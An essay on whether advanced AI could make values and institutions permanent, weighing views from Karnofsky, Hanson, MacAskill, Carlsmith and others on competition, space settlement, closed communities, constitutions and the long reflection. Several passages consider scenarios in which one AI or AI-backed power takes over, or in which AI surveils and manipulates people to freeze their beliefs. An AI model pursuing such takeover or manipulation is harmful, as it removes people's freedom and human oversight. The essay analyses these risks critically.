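In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the two weakest parts of his case that this could be the most important century in history. He had supported it mainly with a short discussion of digital people and a physicist's informal notes. He thinks much of his case would hold without lock-in, because people alive now may still have the last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different.

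He still finds lock-in plausible, because technology could remove most of what has stopped past rulers from making their societies permanent. Digital people would not age, and they would need so little that they might not run short of resources for billions of years. A government that controlled the computers they lived on could watch everything they did and program their whole world to reset whenever something important changed. Democracies might also become more willing to make their arrangements permanent, because they now change policies partly to improve people's lives and would have less reason to do so once there was little left to improve.

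Competition between societies is the main exception. A government with complete control at home could still lose to a stronger one. Karnofsky gives three reasons why competition might stop causing change: whoever first automates research could get far ahead of everyone else, the great powers could divide the galaxy between them, or space settlements could turn out to be easy to defend.

Hanson doubts that anyone will get far enough ahead to shut out change. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he says that only one scenario seems remotely able to produce a permanent takeover, in which a single AI improves extremely fast and overtakes everyone else, and he has long been sceptical of it. He adds that many immortal beings could keep competing with each other, as bacteria do, which biologists once thought were immortal.

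The size of the lead depends on how much AI speeds up research. Karnofsky suggests that a lead of a few months could amount to several centuries of progress. Fitting 300 years of progress into three months would require research to go 1,200 times as fast as usual. At 100 times the usual speed, a three-month lead would amount to 25 years. A 25-year lead could decide an ordinary war, but rivals might steal the technology or still be able to deter an attack with nuclear weapons. Hanson's doubt therefore seems reasonable unless research speeds up enormously and the leader can keep its discoveries secret.

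Even if competition continued, the result might be predictable. Karnofsky thinks competition could fill the galaxy with the hardest-working and most aggressive beings, much as in Assadi's evolutionary future. People who wanted the future to stay open and surprising might have to protect it with rules that preserved variety and perhaps some randomness.

### Settling space

Space makes it harder for one power to control everyone. By Bostrom's definition, a government of the whole Earth would stop being a singleton once there were independent colonies within reach. It would also have trouble catching people who left. If a ship left at a tenth of the speed of light with a 50-year head start, pursuers travelling 10% faster would need 500 years to catch it. By then it could have passed hundreds of stars where its passengers might have settled.

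A dominant institution might avoid this problem by sending out its own settlers first. Forethought argues that each expedition could carry an exact copy of the founding values, along with rules for resolving differences between colonies that later met. If the institution wanted only to outlive the Earth, it could stay in a few neighbouring solar systems, where messages would take a few years to arrive.

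If settlements are easy to defend, many groups could lock in their own values. A liberal colony and a tyrannical one might last equally long, and neither could do much about the other. This would weaken the argument that one power will rule permanently, but strengthen the argument that change will stop in particular places. Very distant groups would eventually lose contact anyway. Forethought cites a prediction that in about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will leave only a few dozen of the nearest galaxies within reach. Assadi's figure is earlier, at tens of billions of years. A power that controlled all the galaxies still within reach would never meet another rival.

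Hanson expects any civilisation from Earth to face alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so he doesn't think one power could shut out change forever. Forethought agrees that aliens are the most likely thing to upset an otherwise permanent order, unless territory is so easy to defend that each side keeps what it has. But a billion years is five million times as long as liberal democracy has existed, so the prospect of aliens is little comfort to anyone worried about a permanent dictatorship. Aliens would be a bigger problem for a regime that had stayed stable by banning new technology, because it would be badly prepared to meet them.

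### Communities that stay the same

Values might also stop changing in some communities while they keep changing quickly everywhere else. Parents who want to protect their children from modern culture now have to check every book, website and friend, and sheltered children may have worse job prospects. Some AI researchers think AI could remove most of these drawbacks. It could write thousands of exciting novels that never cast doubt on the family's faith, teach university mathematics without mentioning evolution, and read every message a child receives.

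AI might also give parents better reasons to isolate their children, because it could try out new ideas and fashions much faster than human writers can, and study each person closely enough to manipulate them. Small communities could use AI to keep their members' attention more easily, since they would no longer depend on a few talented writers of their own. A congregation that did this might still be teaching in the year 3000 that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old.

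This scenario requires that people keep control of AI and that no small group seizes power, since either an AI or a dictator could break up the community. It also assumes that governments share the wealth from AI, so that families can live without ordinary jobs, and that they leave parents about as free as they are now. Finally, it requires believers to care more about their particular beliefs than about believing what they would conclude if they knew more.

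Optimists doubt the last assumption, because they expect that people with better information and more time to think will give up clearly false beliefs. But someone whose AI adviser said that their religion was mistaken could switch to an adviser that disagreed. Some people probably would, though others leave strict religions even now, despite great personal hardship.

Small differences in the share of children who stay would greatly affect a closed community's size over the centuries. Suppose a community has just enough children to replace the parents, a generation takes 28 years, and nobody joins from outside. If 85% of the children stay, as among the Amish, the community would shrink to about 0.3% of its original size after 35 generations, around the year 3000. If AI raised that share to 98%, about half would remain. The Amish make up for their losses with large families, but a community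 with good enough AI would not need them. If its members stopped ageing, it could survive without any children.

Goldstein and Salib argue that groups tend to shrink if they avoid debate, and this applies here too. In their example, a prophet who retreats to the desert hears no opposing views but may die there without followers. Their argument is less convincing if taxes on AI pay for the prophet's food.

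But a community that lived on public money would depend on the public's tolerance. Governments already disagree about how much freedom to give parents. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that Amish parents could take their children out of school after the eighth grade, while Germany bans home schooling almost completely. If values kept changing, voters might eventually decide that children had a right to learn about the outside world, and make the payments conditional on teaching them about it.

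Communities can also change without outside influence. Japan banned Christianity in 1614, but some villagers near Nagasaki kept practising it in secret, without clergy, until a French priest met them in 1865. By then, some of their Latin and Portuguese prayers had become impossible to understand. Many joined the Catholic Church, but others preferred the version they had inherited. AI could have preserved every word of the prayers, but it could also have helped the government find the villagers.

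A community's own AI might also bring in outside values. Few congregations could build an advanced AI, so most would have to adapt one from a large company, and models can pick up political leanings even from training on neutral tasks. A community that refused all updates could avoid new influences from its AI, but the old AI might be unable to protect it from newer AIs.

If such communities were small, they might make little difference to anyone else. But they could have lasting political power if a country limited the vote to people alive when AGI arrived, perhaps to stop anyone from winning elections by making copies. If those voters also stopped ageing, the electorate would hardly change, so a group with fixed views that began as a tenth of voters would still be about a tenth in the year 3000.

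## Should anyone try to make present arrangements permanent?

People who value liberal institutions could lose them without choosing to, because societies with harsher arrangements might outgrow or defeat theirs, much as farming societies did to foragers. Anyone who thinks losing liberal institutions would be a disaster has a reason to make at least some protections permanent while they still can.

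### Protections worth fixing

Constitutions already make some arrangements harder to change. Goldstein and Salib point out that a society can protect minorities by changing how votes count, or by putting some decisions beyond the reach of ordinary lawmaking, as the American Bill of Rights does. Germany's 1949 constitution goes further. Its "eternity clause" bars any amendment that would undermine human dignity, democracy or the federal system. The drafters added it partly because, in March 1933, parliament had used the normal amendment procedure to let Hitler's cabinet make laws on its own. Another article still lets the German people replace the whole constitution, including this clause.

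The case for such rules is strongest where a mistake would be hard to undo. A parliament can correct a bad tax rate the next year, but it may never be able to restore elections once it has abolished them. If AGI makes it easier to seize power and harder to take it back, abolishing elections will be an even worse mistake than it is now.

Some people want to preserve much more than this. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile, so that losing even one could ruin the future. Beings who never got bored, for example, might spend eternity repeating a single ideal experience. On this view, almost every detail of what people care about has to survive, so preserving courts and elections would not be enough.

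Carlsmith points out that some of his own friends would ruin the future by Yudkowsky's standard, because they hold moral views on which endless repetition of a perfect experience would be fine. If small differences in values matter that much, you can't safely trust anyone else with the future, or even yourself once further reading has changed your values. Carlsmith does not think Yudkowsky holds this view, and he doubts several of its premises. But anyone who wants to preserve "our" values has to say whose values those are, and the more detail they want to preserve, the fewer people will agree with them.

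### What earlier generations would have kept

The usual argument against permanence is that earlier generations would have preserved their worst mistakes. American politicians tried to do this with slavery. The Constitution of 1787 ruled out any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. In early 1861, both houses of Congress passed an amendment that would have stopped any later amendment from giving Congress power over slavery in the states. Abraham Lincoln said in his first speech as president that he had no objection to making this protection irrevocable. The Civil War began that April, only a few states ratified the amendment, and in 1865 a different one abolished slavery. If the politicians of 1861 had had an army of AIs loyal to their amendment, and not just a legal text, slavery might have lasted much longer.

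Like earlier generations, ours is probably making a comparable mistake. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of them raised on factory farms, and our descendants may find this as hard to excuse as we find slavery. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) notes that philosophers have described ideal societies since Plato, and many of those societies now look terrible. He expects our own visions of an ideal society to look just as bad to later generations. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he says we should assume that we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like.

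This is a good argument against preserving everything, but a weaker one against preserving only the corrections of past wrongs. Someone who thinks abolition corrected a terrible wrong has good reason to want a permanent ban on slavery. The ban might contain an error, for example if its definition of a person left out digital minds, but it would probably do much less harm than making all present arrangements permanent.

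### Jefferson's nineteen years

Even a generation that made no mistakes might have no right to bind the next one. Thomas Jefferson made this argument to James Madison in a letter from Paris in September 1789. He wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", a legal term for the right to use something without damaging it. From mortality tables, he worked out that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years. By then, the majority that had agreed to a law would no longer exist. He concluded that every law and constitution should expire after 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer was an act of force, not of right.

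Jefferson considered the reply that people can repeal any law they dislike, but he thought factions, bribery and unequal representation made repeal harder than it looked.

Madison answered in February 1790. He feared the country might have no government between one constitution and the next, and that property would lose value as each deadline approached. He also thought the living owed something for the improvements they had inherited. The debt from the American Revolution, for example, had paid for benefits that later generations would enjoy. Finally, he thought people who left an old law in place had silently agreed to it.

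Madison was probably right about the practical problems. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that the median constitution has in fact lasted 19 years, though hardly ever because its drafters set a deadline. But his point about silent agreement works only if people can change the law. At Jefferson's rate, there would be more than fifty majorities in a thousand years. If the later ones could not repeal the first one's rules, their silence would not show that they agreed.

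Jefferson's own plan needs one permanent rule, however. Each generation can choose its own laws only if no generation can abolish the deadline.

### The lock-in paradox

MacAskill calls this kind of problem the lock-in paradox. In *What We Owe the Future*, as quoted in Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he says people must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He would protect certain forms of free speech and encourage political experiments. He also suggests international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market. He expects that without such rules, the ideologies that produce the greatest military power would suppress all the others.

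A reader commenting on Carlsmith's *On the abolition of man* suggests a simpler version, in which each generation could revoke anything it inherited but could not stop the next from doing the same. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a similar arrangement between communities, in which each would pursue its own ideal, nobody could impose an ideal on others, and anyone could leave.

Rules like these still favour some ways of life over others. A religion that requires its followers to silence heretics could not survive unchanged under a permanent right to free speech. The right to leave would be of little use to someone who had grown up in a community sealed off by AI, unless an outside authority required some education. Many such communities would see that requirement as an attack on their values.

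### A long reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord and MacAskill have proposed putting off irreversible decisions. In what they call the long reflection, humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then work out what is really valuable, and only then commit itself to a set of values or settle other stars. Ord suggested that the reflection might take centuries or more. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, which suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years. MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years.

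Goldstein and Salib object that liberal societies grow and that growth changes them radically. At 3% a year, the economy would be about 370 times larger after 200 years. They argue that people could spend 200 years preparing for such a change only by preventing it in the meantime, which might mean banning space settlement and AI development. Limiting the economy to a single doubling over that time would mean holding growth to about 0.35% a year.

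This objection works well against a period of reflection in which society stands still, but MacAskill asks only that people avoid irreversible actions. World output has grown about a hundredfold since 1820, and in that time people abolished slavery and gave women the vote, so fast growth need not stop people from changing their minds. Growth would be a problem if it led to something irreversible, such as a race to claim other stars.

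Goldstein and Salib also consider two milder versions of the long reflection. Perhaps it has already begun, since liberal societies have been arguing about what is valuable for centuries. In that case, Goldstein and Salib are unsure what its supporters want to add. Or a superintelligent AI might do the reflecting, fitting as much thinking into an hour as people would do in millions of years. If its conclusions were very different from what people believed, a government could force everyone to accept them, which would be illiberal. If the AI could only argue for its conclusions like anyone else, Goldstein and Salib suspect it might not persuade many people.

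MacAskill now accepts that the reflection might be quick, because superintelligence could do so much thinking. But a shorter reflection would not necessarily see less change, since superintelligence would probably speed up growth as well. Over five years, the economy would grow by only 16% at a 3% annual rate, but it would grow 32-fold if it doubled every year.

In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Wei Dai doubts that reflection would lead to agreement. People disagree about which arguments are good, and Dai thinks most lack the ability or the philosophical background to examine their own values well. They also adopt moral views partly to gain status, and admitting this would lose them status. Dai thinks the world would need a method of doing philosophy so convincing that everyone accepted it. That requirement seems too demanding, since most countries abolished slavery without agreeing on why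 it was wrong. But the difficulty of reaching agreement is a serious problem for anyone who wants a final answer before settling the stars.

### Who would enforce the pause?

Hanson opposes a long reflection in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021). In his review of MacAskill's book, he says that more deliberation probably wouldn't hurt, though he doubts it has changed values much in the past. He worries more that any body able to make the whole world reflect, or to limit competition between countries, might also be strong enough to impose its own values permanently. Hanson guesses that values would converge much faster under such a body than through competition, and he complains that MacAskill does not consider this risk.

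MacAskill's comparison with antitrust law supports Hanson's warning. A government can break up a company because it is far more powerful than any company. Nobody has that much power over India or China, so enforcing a rule against very populous countries would require a new power that could overrule both. Hanson's warning applies much less to rules that a country adopts for itself, such as a constitutional right to free speech, or to treaties that countries enforce against one another. But these weaker measures might not stop one country from outgrowing the rest.

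Hanson and MacAskill also disagree about what they would be sorry to lose. Hanson would rather have strange descendants who keep expanding than a civilisation that stops to stay familiar. A commenter on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* thinks this is a basic difference in values. The commenter says that the society in *The Age of Em* would contain very little of what people now value, yet Hanson does not seem to find it undesirable. People who do find it undesirable have more reason to accept some control over competition. They should still take Hanson's warning seriously, because a central power could also impose values they hate.

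### Viatopia

MacAskill has since proposed a broader idea, viatopia, which includes the long reflection as one version. A viatopia is a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He compares reaching it to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before they know where they should go. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, and debates in which the better arguments tend to win. It also needs to be hard to overturn, so even a viatopia would require a little lock-in.

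He offers this as an alternative both to planning a perfect society and to solving the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks the second approach gives too little guidance when the problems all arrive at once. For example, it would not tell people whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain time. One commenter asks why people who are bad at describing a utopia should be any better at describing a viatopia. MacAskill's essay suggests an answer by analogy with teenagers, who can know that a good education will help even if they have no idea what they want to do in life. The analogy is convincing for wealth and knowledge, which are useful for almost any purpose, but less so for questions such as how much power AIs should have, where the right answer may depend on what kind of future people want.

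MacAskill also formally defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. The expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by the probability a well-informed observer would give each one. The best feasible outcome is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. A society with a 60% chance of that outcome and a 40% chance of a worthless one would qualify. So would a society certain to end up exactly half as good as the best feasible outcome, even though Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* counts a future as near-best only if it is at least 90% as good.

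Goldstein and Salib test this definition with an example. A small group of well-meaning people might try to seize power and end democracy. They have a 20% chance of success, which would eventually lead to a society worth 50% of the maximum. If the country instead keeps its liberal institutions, it is certain to reach a society worth 45%. Assuming a failed coup produces nothing of value, the expected value of the coup is 0.2 × 50% = 10%, far less than 45%. Yet only the coup offers any chance of a viatopia, and Goldstein and Salib are unsure which plan MacAskill's view would recommend.

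MacAskill's definition only covers which societies count as viatopias, so it gives no reason to choose either the coup or the liberal plan. But he also says that viatopia should guide people's decisions. If that means maximising the chance of reaching the 50% line, people should choose the coup, which would be absurd, but if it means maximising the future's expected value, they should choose the liberal plan. His other views suggest that he would choose the liberal plan. He thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but that a surviving future would probably be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. A future guaranteed to be 45% as good would be an enormous improvement.

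Goldstein and Salib's example also gives value as a percentage of the best that is physically possible, while MacAskill measures it against the best feasible outcome, which may be worth much less. If the best feasible outcome were worth 80% of the physical maximum, the liberal society's 45% would be about 56% on MacAskill's scale, and that society would already be a viatopia. However, Goldstein and Salib could easily change their numbers to avoid this.

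MacAskill's definition of an outcome covers the whole history of a society, so someone could hold that no future that began with a dictator seizing power could be near-best. On that view, the coup might not lead to a viatopia even if it succeeded. MacAskill allows for this view but does not insist on it, and he does not seem to have replied to the example. The example is a good reason not to treat 50% as a target, but it does not show that his view favours coups.

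Goldstein and Salib would not draw any such line. They would choose liberal institutions even if those could achieve only 10% of the possible value, as long as nothing else would do better. That is a good reason to keep liberal institutions until something better turns up, but not to make them permanent, because people could not then switch to something better.

### Freedom for future people

Schmidt argues that concern for the far future supports liberalism, but he wants to protect freedom rather than any particular set of institutions. He understands freedom as what people are actually able to do. He wants laws and social norms to spread it well among present and future people, giving extra weight to those who have the least of it. Future people matter a great deal here because there may be so many of them. One of the lower estimates he cites is 100 trillion, or about 12,500 for every person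 alive today.

That number is a reason both for and against permanence, because a permanent arrangement would benefit a vast number of people if it protected them and harm just as many if it were a mistake.

Schmidt mentions a German case that shows how a court can protect future freedom without fixing future values. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled against the government's climate law because it put off so much of the reduction in emissions that the later cuts would have severely restricted people's freedom. The court limited the burden that Germans could pass on, but it did not tell later Germans how to live. A permanent ban on slavery could be justified in the same way, because it removes one option and protects far more, but a permanent tax code would be much harder to defend.

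### When is it right to shape future values?

Whatever people decide about institutions, they will also influence what their successors want. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the Christian writer C. S. Lewis imagined a generation that could make its descendants want whatever it chose. A few hundred people would then rule billions who came later. Lewis thought this would be tyranny unless both the rulers and their descendants answered to an objective morality.

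Carlsmith thinks Lewis's idea of tyranny is too broad. Suppose you can create either Alice, who cares only about paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy and beauty. If you choose Bob, he will be glad to exist and as free as anyone else to act on his values. That is very different from breaking into Alice's house and rewiring her brain to make her more like Bob.

Carlsmith thinks it can be wrong to choose who will exist. A dictator who filled the future with happy, loyal copies of himself would look like a tyrant, even though he had not rewired anyone. Current AI training also repeatedly changes a system that already exists. If AIs have interests that matter morally, training them might be closer to rewiring Alice than to creating Bob.

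Carlsmith thinks that when we try to influence people who already exist, it matters what method we use and whether they agree to the influence, understand it and can walk away. He would be happy for someone to try to change his moral views with a thought experiment, but not by editing his brain. He makes exceptions for some emergencies, and thinks you could use a dart that made a Nazi permanently kind if that were the only way to stop him from killing five children. His reason is that the dart would prevent the murders, not that the Nazi has different values, so it would not justify using the dart on a peaceful neighbour who loved paperclips.

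If the present generation stepped back completely, accidents, natural selection and other people would still shape future values, and Carlsmith doesn't see why those should always have a better claim to do so. Parents face a similar problem, since young children don't yet have settled values to respect and parents have to shape them somehow. This is a good reply to the idea that letting competition decide is neutral. Carlsmith also thinks humanity is nowhere near ready to use this kind of power, and that it should become much wiser and find a fair, politically legitimate process before making any irrevocable choice.

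By these standards, liberal societies may teach children to value elections, as long as the children can argue back and later vote for something else. It would be much harder to justify building millions of AI voters who could never come to oppose elections, even if those voters were happy and elections deserved to last.
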